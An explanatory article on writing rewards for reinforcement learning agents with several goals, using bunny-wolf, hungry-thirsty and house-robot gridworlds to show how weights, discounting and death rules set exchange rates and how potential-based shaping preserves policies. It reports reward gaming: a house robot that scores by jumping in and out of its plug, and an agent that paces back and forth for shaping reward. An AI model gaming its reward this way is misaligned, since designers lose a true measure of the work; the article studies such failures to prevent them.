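# Writing rewards for agents with several goals: how designers set the trade-off between food, danger and survival

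## Agents with several goals and one reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to behave by acting and receiving a number, called the reward, after each action. Training makes the agent seek a high total reward. Reward design is writing the rule that produces these numbers.

Writing a reward is hard even when the agent has one goal, and most agents have several. A delivery robot has to reach the customer, conserve its battery and keep out of people's way. A simulated animal has to eat and avoid predators. The agent usually receives a single number at each step, so that number has to reflect all of its goals. Whoever writes the reward rule decides how much danger a given amount of food justifies, even if they never think of it as a decision.

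### States, actions and returns

At each time step, the agent is in some *state*, meaning everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, and it takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, and the *reward function* assigns a number to what just happened. A *policy* pairs every state with an action, or with a probability for each action.

In one example, a bunny stands in a corridor with a carrot top one square to its west and a whole carrot three squares to its east. Eating the carrot top gives a reward of 1, and eating the whole carrot gives 1.5. Moving without eating gives 0, and the run ends when the bunny eats. The state is the square where the bunny stands, and the only actions are moving west and moving east.

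The better direction depends on what a delay costs. The *return* is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the one after, and so on. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, going west has a return of 1 and going east has a return of 0.9² × 1.5 = 1.215, so the best policy is to walk to the whole carrot. With γ = 0.8 and the same rewards, going east has a return of only 0.8² × 1.5 = 0.96, so the bunny should take the carrot top. The discount factor also roughly indicates how far ahead the agent looks. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

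The value Q(s,a) of an action a in a state s is the return the agent can expect if it takes a in s and behaves as well as possible from then on. On the bunny's starting square, with γ = 0.9, Q is 1 for west and 1.215 for east. An agent with the right Q-values would need nothing else, since it could pick the action with the highest value in every state. A learning agent starts with guesses and corrects them. In Q-learning, the method that Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave their simulated agents, each step shifts the old guess part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

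Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′,b)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the shift, and s′ is the new state. Suppose every guess starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The first time the bunny steps onto the whole carrot, the value of that last step rises from 0 to 0.75. The next time the bunny goes east from the previous square on its path, the value of that move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.34. Value spreads backwards from the carrot, one square at a time. The agent also sometimes takes a random action, because a bunny that had once found the carrot top might otherwise never try the other direction. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent seeks the highest average return.

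Combining several goals into one reward relies on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of one number. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that even if the hypothesis holds, it doesn't help the designer come up with that number.

### Reward, task metric and fitness

Training increases an agent's return, which may not be what the designer cares about. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the *task metric*, which measures success, from the reward function, which the designer uses in training. Training on the task metric directly would be simplest, but task metrics are often sparse, for instance 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and an agent that has never succeeded has seen only zeros. Designers therefore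 tend to train with a reward that gives more frequent feedback, then judge the finished agent by the task metric.

*MLREF*, a paper from 2026 on producing rewards with language models, contains a compact formal version of this. For each candidate reward function R, let π_R be the policy that comes out of training on R, and let F measure how well a policy does the task. The best reward function is then the one whose policy scores highest on F:

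R* = argmax F(π_R)

The definition in *MLREF* does not require R to look like F. An odd reward that leads to good behaviour is better than one that looks like F but fails to produce good behaviour.

Engineers often call F the "fitness function", which can be confused with biological fitness, or reproductive success. Singh and colleagues deliberately borrowed the word from biology. In their account, evolution hard-wired certain rewards into animals because those rewards helped the animals' ancestors reproduce, and each animal learns from them during its own life. These rewards can look quite different from the fitness they promote. No agent in the simulations has offspring, however, so fitness there is a count that the experimenters keep, which makes it a task metric. A bunny that eats well for years but never breeds could have a high return, an excellent score for carrots eaten and a biological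 fitness of zero.

Neighbouring fields have their own terms for what reinforcement learning calls the return. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) match it with "utility" in utility theory and with the negative of "cost" in control theory.

### The bunny-wolf world

Researchers like to study trade-offs in small worlds. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses one adapted from earlier work by Sprague and Ballard. A bunny lives on a 5×5 grid and can move north, south, east or west. Food lies on one square, and when the bunny reaches it, the bunny eats and new food appears elsewhere. There is also a wolf, which eats the bunny if they meet, and the bunny then reappears in a new place. The world has no fixed start and no end.

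The bunny, the food and the wolf can each be on any of 25 squares, which makes 25³ = 15,625 states. Simpkins and Isbell cut this down by splitting the agent into *modules*, each of which learns one goal from its own reward. The food module needs only the positions of the bunny and the food, the wolf module only those of the bunny and the wolf, so each faces 625 states. An *arbitrator* then decides which module's preferred action the bunny takes. The rewards per step are these:

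| What happens in the step | Food module | Wolf module | Score for the whole agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bunny eats | +1.0 | +0.1 | 1.0 |
| The bunny meets the wolf | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Neither | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.5 |

The −0.1 stands for growing hunger and the +0.1 for having lived a little longer. The score in the last column is both the task metric and the reward from which the arbitrator learns. That makes it a *global reward*, a single reward function that scores the agent as a whole. Simpkins and Isbell designed the arrangement for the case where different people write the modules.

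### The hungry-thirsty world

The goals in the bunny-wolf world conflict, whereas in the hungry-thirsty world, which Singh and colleagues introduced, one goal is a precondition of the other. The agent lives on a 6×6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is always available in one corner and water in another. These corners stay fixed during an agent's lifetime but vary between lifetimes. Besides moving, the agent can eat and drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water, and afterwards thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts ten steps on average.

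Success is the number of steps the agent spends not hungry. Drinking does not itself count towards success, but the agent cannot just stay at the food, because it eventually gets thirsty and eating then fails.

Booth and colleagues shrank the grid to 4×4 and gave the agent 200 steps. Even on this small grid, the agent can become thirsty while walking from one corner to another. The corners are at least three moves apart, and the chance of still being free of thirst after three steps is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. Under the best policy, the agent moves between the corners, going to the water when thirsty and to the food otherwise.

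A reward function in their version consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | a | b |
| **Not hungry** | c | d |

Setting a and b to 0 and c and d to 1 reproduces the task metric exactly. A designer might prefer to make b higher than a, so that the agent gets some reward for drinking even before it has eaten. Both research groups ran experiments on how much higher b should be. If b is too high, the agent stays at the water and keeps drinking.

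### The exchange rate

Designers usually build a global reward as a weighted sum. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, write it as

r(s,a) = α₁r₁(s,a) + α₂r₂(s,a) + … + α_K r_K(s,a)

Each r is a *reward term*, the part of the reward that concerns one goal, and each α is now a *weight* rather than the learning rate above. Suppose one term gives +1 per meal and another gives −1 per death. With weights of 1 and 20, one death cancels twenty meals, so the *exchange rate* is twenty meals per death. Multiplying both weights by ten does not change the best policy, because only their ratio matters.

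A reward function contains such a rate whether or not anyone chose it. In the bunny's score, an uneventful step is worth 0.5. A meal adds 0.5 to that and a meeting with the wolf subtracts 0.5, so one extra meal makes up for one extra death. That may be reasonable when the bunny comes back to life. But if the wolf ended the run for good, death would forfeit all future reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value that Simpkins and Isbell used, an uneventful future is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, so it would take ten meals to make up for a death, even though the table of rewards is the same. The rate therefore depends on the rules of the world and the discount factor as well as on the weights.

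In a driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe trip has a return of 10, leaving the car parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten then averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is better than staying parked. Five safe trips offset one crash, so driving has the higher average until the car crashes on one trip in six. A designer who chose −50 because it looked bad enough next to 10 would have accepted such crash rates without noticing. Knox and colleagues convert rates of this kind into kilometres per collision, because people have some idea of what is acceptable in that unit.

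Outside engineering, hardly anyone puts numbers on such trade-offs. A person who drives across town for bread accepts a small risk of a crash. The same person may stay at home in a snowstorm, so they must be applying something like an exchange rate between bread and risk, but they would struggle to state it. Some government agencies do put a figure on such risks. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020, as Knox and colleagues report, and uses such figures to put a price on reducing a small risk of death. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything a self-driving car does in money, so that the terms could be added without weights. Much of it is hard to convert, since the penalties for breaking traffic law alone include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes time in prison. Passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and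 regulators would also weigh the terms differently.

The designer can't count on the customer to set the trade-off either. According to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, the owners of a system often have no clear picture of what they want to optimise. An agent learns to improve one measure, and somebody discovers only afterwards that another should not have got worse. They write that much of the work of putting reinforcement learning into real systems goes into deciding how to trade off the objectives.

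### Writing the reward or learning it

Designers can get the numbers in two broad ways. One is to write them by hand. The designer picks the terms and weights, trains an agent, looks at what it does and revises. Often two people share the job: an expert who knows the task but not reinforcement learning, and a practitioner who turns the expert's wishes into a formula. *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, a 2026 paper on choosing among policies with several objectives, says that designers often set the weights in advance and then adjust them by trial and error. The paper is about how to improve on this process.

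Language models have recently taken over part of the work of writing rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, puts 14 published methods into a common framework. In a typical method, a language model reads a description of the task, drafts several reward functions as code, and revises the best of them after seeing how the agents trained on them behaved. Most of these rewards are still weighted sums, and later revisions mainly tune the coefficients.

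The other way is to learn the reward from data. In inverse reinforcement learning, people demonstrate the task and an algorithm infers a reward that would explain their behaviour. People can also pick the better of two behaviours, or give feedback while the agent acts. Where a task metric exists, a program can search through many reward functions and keep the one whose agent scores best. Methods that learn from people have traditionally estimated only the weights of a given list of terms, so someone still had to decide which terms to include, such as one for the wolf.

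## Setting the numbers by hand

Writing a reward by hand roughly means naming its purpose, listing the events that matter to that purpose, giving each event a number, calculating which trades those numbers make worthwhile, and revising whatever looks wrong. People tend to neglect the calculation. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox reports that even experts reason poorly about how rewards add up over time.

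### From a purpose to three numbers

Simpkins and Isbell admit that it isn't obvious how to write the bunny's global reward, and they offer two rules of thumb. The first is to keep asking why the bunny should do each thing. It should eat and avoid the wolf "to live longer", so they name the overall goal LiveLongProsper. The second is to imagine the score in a video game. In Pac-Man, the player eats pellets and cherries and flees from ghosts or chases them, all to raise the score. With either rule, the designer looks for one goal that both eating and fleeing serve, then sets the reward for each by how much it contributes to that goal.

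The designer's goal determines which events should earn reward. If survival were the only goal, the only rewarded event would be surviving another step. In a world where hungry bunnies starve, the agent would learn from that reward alone to eat and to weigh food against danger. But bunnies can't starve in the bunny-wolf world, so a bunny rewarded only for staying alive would have no reason to eat. Simpkins and Isbell therefore define the goal as getting as much food per step as possible, and their score gives points directly for meals.

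Knox similarly advises engineers to measure outcomes and leave the agent to find out how to achieve them. The designer picks the fewest outcomes that separate success from failure, then finds a per-step quantity for each that adds up to the right total. For example, a reward of −1 per step until the goal adds up to the negative of the time taken, and a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise has an average return equal to the chance of winning. A person can easily interpret such returns. Knox then suggests combining the quantities in a weighted sum, which the designer should "stubbornly try to make" work, and adjusting the weights until the reward function ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, as the designer would. Knox calls this only a sketch, since the field has no established best practices.

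The bunny's three possible events are easy to rank, and Simpkins and Isbell space their values evenly, with 1 for a meal, 0.5 for a step with neither food nor wolf, and 0 for meeting the wolf. Changing the middle value to 0.1 or 0.9 would keep the same ranking but change how much danger the bunny accepts for food.

### What a death costs

Suppose the bunny can either wait in safety for one step or run for food that the wolf might reach first. If it runs, it dies with probability p and otherwise eats.

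In Simpkins and Isbell's world, the bunny reappears after the wolf eats it. If we ignore whether it reappears in a good or bad place, the future is worth the same after a death as after a meal, so only the reward for the present step matters. Idling gives a reward of 0.5. The dash gives an average of (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0, or 1 − p, so it is the better choice when p is below 50 per cent. At that *break-even risk*, the bunny gets one meal for each death, which is the one-to-one exchange rate from the previous section.

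Now let death end the run, and let the alternative be to idle for ever. Idling is worth

V = 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5/(1 − γ)

A successful dash pays 1 for the meal and leaves the bunny free to idle from the next step on, which makes 1 + γV. A failed one pays 0, and nothing follows. The two choices are equally good when

(1 − p)(1 + γV) = V, which gives p = (1 − γ)/(2 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, V is 5 and a successful dash is worth 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. The bunny should dash only if it survives more than 5/5.5 of the time, so the break-even risk is 1/11. With γ = 0.99, V is 50, a successful dash is worth 50.5, and the break-even risk is 0.5/50.5, or 1/101.

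A death is equivalent to losing ten meals when γ = 0.9, as in the previous section, and a hundred meals when γ = 0.99.

| What death does | γ | Loss from a death | Meals per death | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bunny reappears | any | 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The run ends | 0.9 | 5 | 10 | 1/11 |
| The run ends | 0.99 | 50 | 100 | 1/101 |

The rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1 in every row, so a designer who read only the reward function could not tell whether the bunny would accept a 50 per cent risk from the wolf or refuse a 2 per cent risk.

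The rule about death may be in a different file from the reward. *Aquarium*, a program for predator-and-prey simulations by Kölle, Erpelding and colleagues (2024), has a setting that immediately returns captured prey to the water at a random spot, which conveniently keeps the number of prey constant. Someone who switched it off for an unrelated reason would also change how much a fish loses by being caught.

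Designers can just as easily change the discount factor without thinking about danger. Knox distinguishes a discount factor that is part of the problem, and so helps define good behaviour, from one that is part of the learning algorithm. Programmers lower the second to make learning more stable, and in the deep reinforcement learning work Knox has seen, it is usually 0.99 or less. The shorter each time step, the less time it takes for the weight given to future events to shrink. A self-driving car that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99 gives an event 23 seconds away a tenth of its full weight, and an event a little over a minute away a thousandth. Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the definition of any problem that has a natural end.

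Without discounting, a time limit sets the break-even risk instead. If the bunny has T steps left and death is final, idling is worth 0.5T and a successful dash is worth 1 + 0.5(T − 1), so the break-even risk is 1/(T + 1). This is 1/101 with a hundred steps left, 1/11 with ten, and 1/2 on the last step, when the bunny has no later rewards to lose. A bunny that can observe how many steps are left should therefore take more risks towards the end.

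The break-even risk also depends on how much reward the bunny can expect if it survives. All of these figures assume that idling is its best alternative to dashing. If it can instead find enough safe food to average 0.6 per step, its future is worth 6 rather than 5 with γ = 0.9. The break-even risk for a dash then falls from 9.1 to 7.8 per cent, because the bunny has more to lose by dying.

Adding the same number to every reward can also change which policy is best. Subtracting 0.5 from each of the bunny's rewards makes a meal worth 0.5, an uneventful step 0 and a death −0.5. If the bunny reappears after death, every policy loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. If death is final, idling for ever is now worth 0 instead of 5, a death loses only as much as a meal gains, and the break-even risk returns to 50 per cent for every discount factor. Subtracting another 0.1 makes each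 uneventful step worth −0.1. With γ = 0.9, idling for ever is then worth −1, while meeting the wolf gives −0.6 once, so a bunny with no food in reach does best to run to the wolf. As Knox points out, adding a constant is safe only where all possible runs from a given state have the same length, which excludes most tasks in which the agent can fail early.

### Paying twice for survival

When death is final, the agent loses any reward it would have collected later, so those rewards already encourage survival. Designers who add a separate penalty for dying can easily forget this. Suppose death ends the run, γ is 0.9, and the designer changes the reward for meeting the wolf from 0 to −20. A meal gains 0.5, so the designer expects it to take forty meals to offset one death. It actually takes fifty, because the bunny loses the 20 and also future rewards worth 5. With γ = 0.99, the lost future rewards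 are worth 50, and it takes 140 meals.

Simpkins and Isbell's wolf module has a −1 penalty for meeting the wolf and a +0.1 bonus for every other step. In their world, the bunny comes back, so a meeting gives the module 1.1 less reward than an uneventful step, and the bonus hardly matters. If death were final, the module would also lose all future bonuses, which are worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The penalty and the lost bonuses would then each make up half of the loss from dying. With γ = 0.99, the lost bonuses would make up ten elevenths of it.

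Rewarding food can cause the same trouble. If the bunny starves after, say, twenty steps without eating, a reward for each step alive already makes a meal on the nineteenth step extremely valuable. Adding a bonus for every meal makes the bunny run past the wolf for food it doesn't need. Some designers may still want an extra term, because a meal could matter for its own sake, or a death could be worse than the loss of the steps that would have followed. They should still know what survival is worth before adding it, and asking why the bunny eats is a good way to find out.

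A designer can also choose the exchange rate first and work out the rewards from it. If twenty meals per death seems right, which is a break-even risk of 1/21, a death must be worth 20 × 0.5 = 10 less than an uneventful step or future. If the bunny reappears, the reward for meeting the wolf should be 0.5 − 10 = −9.5. If the run ends and γ is 0.9, it should be 5 − 10 = −5. If the run ends and γ is 0.99, it should be 50 − 10 = +40, which means rewarding the bunny for dying. In that case, it is more sensible to leave death at 0 and raise the reward for a meal from 1 to 3. Each meal then gains 2.5 over an uneventful step, so twenty meals make up for the 50 lost by dying.

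Most people revise the reward by watching the trained agent. Of 24 practitioners in a survey that Knox describes, 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. A designer who watches the agent will notice a bunny that walks into the wolf, but is much less likely to notice a wrong exchange rate. The difference between accepting a risk of 1/11 and one of 1/21 shows only when the bunny faces a risk in between, and then only as a slightly higher death rate. The designer may also be changing the reward to fix behaviour that comes from faults in the learning.

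### Rewards with two values and with three

The exchange rate also explains why some rewards are much easier to write than others. In Humphrys (1997), *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on agents with conflicting goals, there is a proof that the sizes of the numbers make no difference if a reward function has only two values. Let the agent receive r when some good event happens and s otherwise, with r larger than s. An action leads to a sequence of r's and s's, so its value has the form

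Q = c·r + d·s

where c adds up the discounts of the steps on which the good event happens, and d those of all the other steps. Together they cover every step, so c + d = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), whatever the action. Another action has different shares, e and f, with the same sum. Subtracting one value from the other leaves

(c·r + d·s) − (e·r + f·s) = (c − e)(r − s)

Since r − s is positive, the action with the larger share of good events is better. The values of r and s affect only how much better it is.

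For example, let γ = 0.9, and suppose one action brings the good event immediately and never again, so c = 1, while another brings it on each of the next two steps, so e = 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. If the good event gives a reward of 10 and every other step gives 0, the actions are worth 10 and 17.1. If every other step gives 9 instead, they are worth 91 and 91.71. The second action is better in both cases. The designer of an agent that should only pick up dirt can therefore set the reward to 1 for picking it up and 0 for everything else, without tuning either number.

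The proof relies on the task never ending. If the agent can die, c + d is no longer the same for every action, and the choice of numbers matters again. Rewards of 1 for eating and 0 otherwise give a bunny no reason to seek death. Rewards of 0 for eating and −1 otherwise have the same order and the same gap, but they penalize every step on which the bunny doesn't eat, and being killed by the wolf ends the penalties. The sizes of the rewards also matter when several modules, each with its own rewards, compete for control of one body.

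A third value breaks the result even in a task without end. Humphrys gives a counterexample with a best, a middling and a worst reward, r₁, r₂ and r₃. One action leads to four steps of the worst, one of the best, and the middling reward from then on. The other leads to the middling reward throughout. The first action is better if

γ⁴(r₁ − r₂) > (1 + γ + γ² + γ³)(r₂ − r₃)

With γ = 0.9, the best policy switches when the gap between the best and middling rewards is more than about 5.2 times the gap between the middling and worst. If the worst and middling rewards are 0 and 0.5, as for the bunny, the switch happens when the best reward passes about 3.1, even though the order of the three rewards stays the same.

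The bunny's rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 express a trade-off because three values have two gaps between them, and the ratio of those gaps is an exchange rate. The dirt collector's 0 and 1 don't express a trade-off, since stretching the single gap only changes the units. Humphrys found by experiment that it isn't enough to give every good event the maximum reward and every bad event the minimum, and called reward functions the "black art" of reinforcement learning. Humphrys also noted that papers often print odd-looking numbers, which are probably left over from long trial and error.

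### The house robot and its plug

Humphrys had a reward with more than three values to worry about. The thesis tests its methods on a simulated house robot, which lives on a grid of 15 by 15 squares with walls, three entrances and people who wander through. The robot should vacuum the dirt that people drop, stay out of the family's way, follow strangers, put out fires by moving onto them, and return to its plug to recharge and empty its bag. The global reward adds up these points at each step:

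| Event or condition | Points |
|---|---|
| The robot gets in the way of family | −1 |
| It picks up dirt | +1 |
| It puts out a fire | +5 |
| It arrives at the plug | +0.1 |
| There is a stranger it hasn't seen | −0.1 |
| There is a fire | −0.1 |
| The fire is large | −0.5 |

The first three are single events, while Humphrys lists the other four as continuous scores. Some of the exchange rates are easy to read off. Putting out a fire is worth the same as five pieces of dirt, or as staying out of the family's way five times. The penalty for leaving a stranger unwatched for ten steps equals the reward for one piece of dirt.

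Other consequences take longer to notice. The robot loses points while a fire burns and gets 5 points for putting it out, so it gains nearly 5 points from a fire that it puts out quickly. A robot that could light fires could raise its score by lighting them and quickly putting them out, but this one can't, and fires start at random. The reward for collecting dirt has a similar problem. People in the simulation soon replace each piece that the robot picks up, and there are usually about five on the floor. The points measure how much dirt the robot has collected, so they would be higher in a household that dropped more of it.

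The table bases points on the state of the house rather than on what the robot can see, so the robot loses points for a fire even when it cannot detect it. Q-learning can handle these losses if their probabilities are stable. Penalizing only visible fires would reward the robot for looking away.

An earlier version of the design, which Humphrys described in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot*, went wrong by giving the robot 1 point for arriving at the plug, the same as for picking up dirt. Humphrys used the points to compare robots in a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates so far. The winning robot jumped in and out of the plug without stopping, collecting a point on every second step and averaging 29.590 points per 100 steps.

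The robot could have earned at most 50 points from jumping alone. But a fire it ignored would soon have become large, and a large fire took away 0.6 points per step, or 1.2 for every jump out and back. Each jump earned only 1 point, so the robot still had to attend to fires. The designers had set the points for fire, but not those for dirt, high enough to outweigh the points from the plug.

Humphrys cut the reward for the plug to 0.1, which left the loophole open but made it a poor way to earn points. At 0.1 for every second step, jumping earns at most 5 points per 100 steps. Even collecting 0.1 on every step at the plug would earn only 10. The search now found a robot that averaged over 13 by attending to several goals. The repair depends on the other numbers in the table. In a house with little dirt, no strangers and no fires, the plug could again be the best source of points.

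It would also have helped here to ask why the robot should go to the plug. Its bag holds ten pieces of dirt, and once the bag is full, the robot must go to the plug before it can collect more. Emptying the bag lets it earn up to ten more points from dirt, so a robot that gave enough weight to future rewards would go to the plug when its bag was full, without any reward for going. But Humphrys used a discount factor of 0.6 in the learning experiments, which reduces a reward ten steps away to about 1 per cent of its value (0.6⁹). With such a low discount factor, the robot may need an extra reward to make the trip. Rewarding only arrivals with a full bag would have encouraged the trip without rewarding jumps.

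### Arriving and being there

The agent earned the plug reward for moving from elsewhere to the plug. Humphrys discusses whether to reward a change like this or a condition, such as being at the plug. An agent rewarded only for arriving will go the shortest possible distance away and come back, while one rewarded for being there will stay.

Neither kind of reward, for arriving in a state or for staying in it, is right in general. In a smaller simulation, Humphrys had an ant-like creature that had to carry food to its nest while avoiding predators, with separate modules for food, the nest and predators. The nest module earned its reward on arrival, so it lost no reward when the food module then led the creature out. With a reward for every step in the nest, it would have resisted leaving. The food module earned its reward for picking food up. If the reward had been for having food, the module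 would have tried to keep the creature still, since the creature lost its food at the nest. Rewards for arrival made it easier for the modules to share one body, but for a single agent with a global reward, they made it worthwhile to jump into the plug.

The bunny's rewards include both kinds. The reward of 1 for a meal is for an event, and the food moves elsewhere after each meal so that the bunny can't earn the reward again by stepping off the square and back. The reward of 0.5 for an uneventful step is for a condition, being alive and not caught by the wolf. A designer who wanted to leave the food in place would have to reconsider the reward for a meal.

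### Hints that leave the best policy alone

Many rewards of this sort begin as hints, such as a small bonus for getting closer to distant food. Practitioners call this *reward shaping*, and doing it carelessly changes the task. Knox gives the example of an agent that should reach a goal quickly and gets 1 for every step towards it and 0 for every other step. The agent can get a higher return by repeatedly backing away and approaching again than by reaching the goal.

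In the corridor from the previous section, with the carrot top one step west and the whole carrot three steps east, going west was worth 1 and going east 0.96, with γ = 0.8. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for each step east, to help the bunny discover the whole carrot. The walk east gains 0.1 + 0.08 + 0.064 = 0.244 and is now worth about 1.20, so the added reward has made east the better choice.

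Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that can't do this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which says roughly how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs one. Over a whole run that starts in s₀, the extra rewards add up to

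[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only the potential of the starting state remains. Every policy loses this same amount, so the best policy is still the best. If the run can end, the final state must have a potential of 0, or the sum would depend on where the run ended.

For the bunny, let the potential be 0.1 on the starting square, 0.2 and 0.3 on the next two squares to the east, and 0 once the run is over. With γ = 0.8, the three steps east bring extra rewards of 0.06, 0.04 and −0.3. Their discounted sum is 0.06 + 0.032 − 0.192 = −0.1. The single step west brings 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. The returns are now 0.86 for east and 0.90 for west, so west is still better by 0.04. The first two steps east bring small immediate rewards, which give a bunny that has never seen the carrot some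 encouragement to look for it. The bunny gains nothing from pacing back and forth, because stepping back takes away the extra reward for stepping forward.

This would have dealt with the plug as well. To draw the robot towards the plug, the designer could have set a high potential there, which would have rewarded the robot for arriving and penalized it for leaving. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to hints that lacked this form, and they describe how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from the subgoals already reached. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the only other safe changes are those allowed in utility theory, which are multiplying rewards by a positive number and adding a constant. Any other change may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

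For agents that learn a table of Q-values, adding a potential has the same effect as starting with better guesses of those values, a result that Knox credits to Wiewiora. This helps explain why the method is safe, since Q-learning eventually corrects wrong guesses. Knox warns that people often overlook the assumptions, which include a table with a separate entry for each state. A large neural network trained for a limited time may learn a different policy because of the potential, even though the best policy is unchanged.

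Few designers take this precaution. Of 19 papers on self-driving cars that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 used shaping, for instance by rewarding the car for staying near the middle of its lane. Of the eight they studied in detail, none used a recognised safe method or discussed whether the shaping was safe, and only two acknowledged using shaping. Knox advises writing the true reward first and keeping the shaping rewards in a separate function. The designer can then plot both returns during training and see whether the agent is getting better at the task or only collecting more shaping reward.

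Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend shaping to agents whose reward is a list of numbers, one for each goal. With a single global reward, no choice of potential changes the exchange rate. A potential that is low near the wolf may teach the bunny to keep its distance sooner, but if death is final and γ is 0.9, the best policy will still accept a risk of up to one in eleven for a meal. A designer who finds that too high has to change the reward itself.

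## Combining reward terms written by different people

A designer who writes the whole reward function can change the trade-off between food and survival by editing one number. In a larger project, one programmer might write the part of the agent that finds food, while another may have written the wolf-avoidance part years earlier for a different game. Each part's reward function may work well on its own, but neither programmer has decided how much food reward should offset the penalty for dying.

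### Adding up the modules' values

In modular reinforcement learning, all of an agent's modules observe what it does and what follows, so each can update its own Q-values at every step. The simplest arbitrator adds up their values and takes the action with the highest sum:

Q_joint(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) + Q₂(s,a) + … + Q_N(s,a)

Sprague and Ballard published this method in 2003 as GM-Sarsa, where GM stands for "greatest mass", and Russell and Zimdars published it the same year as Q-decomposition. Simpkins and Isbell treat the two as equivalent.

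If the global reward is the sum of the modules' rewards, the agent's expected return under any fixed policy is the sum of the modules' expected returns. Adding the modules' Q-values then gives the value of each action for the whole agent, but only if every module's Q-values are calculated for the policy the agent actually follows.

Q-learning violates that assumption, because each module updates its values as if it would control the agent from then on and always choose the best action for its own goal. Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this an illusion of control. Humphrys shows how it can lead to a poor choice when the modules' values are summed. Suppose one module can collect a reward of 1 now, while two others are several steps from rewards of the same size. With γ = 0.9, collecting the reward has a value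 of 1 for the first module and 0.9⁶, or 0.53, for each of the others. Another action would delay the first module's reward by a step and bring the others a step closer to theirs, so its value is 0.9 for the first and 0.9⁵, or 0.59, for each of the others. The sums are 2.06 for collecting the reward and 2.08 for the other action, so the agent passes up the reward. If the two distant rewards lie in different directions, the agent may later turn away from those too, and keep changing direction without collecting anything.

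GM-Sarsa avoids this by using Sarsa, a learning rule that replaces the best next action with the action a′ that the agent really takes next:

Q_i(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q_i(s,a) + α [r_i + γQ_i(s′,a′)]

If the other modules usually prevent the agent from reaching the food, the food module's values fall accordingly.

### Multiplying one module's rewards by ten

Suppose food lies one square east of the bunny, and the wolf has a 20 per cent chance of catching the bunny there before the bunny eats. Going west is safe. For simplicity, both modules see the whole grid, and the future after this step is worth the same either way, so only the immediate rewards matter. The food module gets 1 for a meal and −0.1 otherwise, so it values going east at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78. The wolf module gets −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 otherwise, so it values going east at 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.12.

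| | Food module | Wolf module | Sum | Wolf module × 10 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.78 | −0.12 | **0.66** | −1.2 | −0.42 |
| West | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.0 | **0.90** |

The bunny originally goes east. Multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten makes it go west, even though each module ranks the two moves as before. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, Simpkins (2017) describes the opposite case, in which the food module's rewards are ten times larger and the bunny walks into the wolf to reach the food behind it.

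Multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten changes the exchange rate between meals and deaths. With the original rewards, the two modules together give 1.1 for a meal, 0 for an uneventful step and −1.1 for meeting the wolf. A meal gains as much as a death loses, so the rate is one meal per death. The score that Simpkins and Isbell use to judge the bunny has the same rate. It gives 1, 0.5 and 0 for these events, and the summed rewards are that score multiplied by 2.2, minus 1.1, which doesn't change the best policy if the task never ends. After the multiplication, the totals are 2, 0.9 and −10.1. A meal now gains 1.1 and a death loses 11, so the rate is ten meals per death, and the bunny should refuse a meal that carries a risk of death above 1/11.

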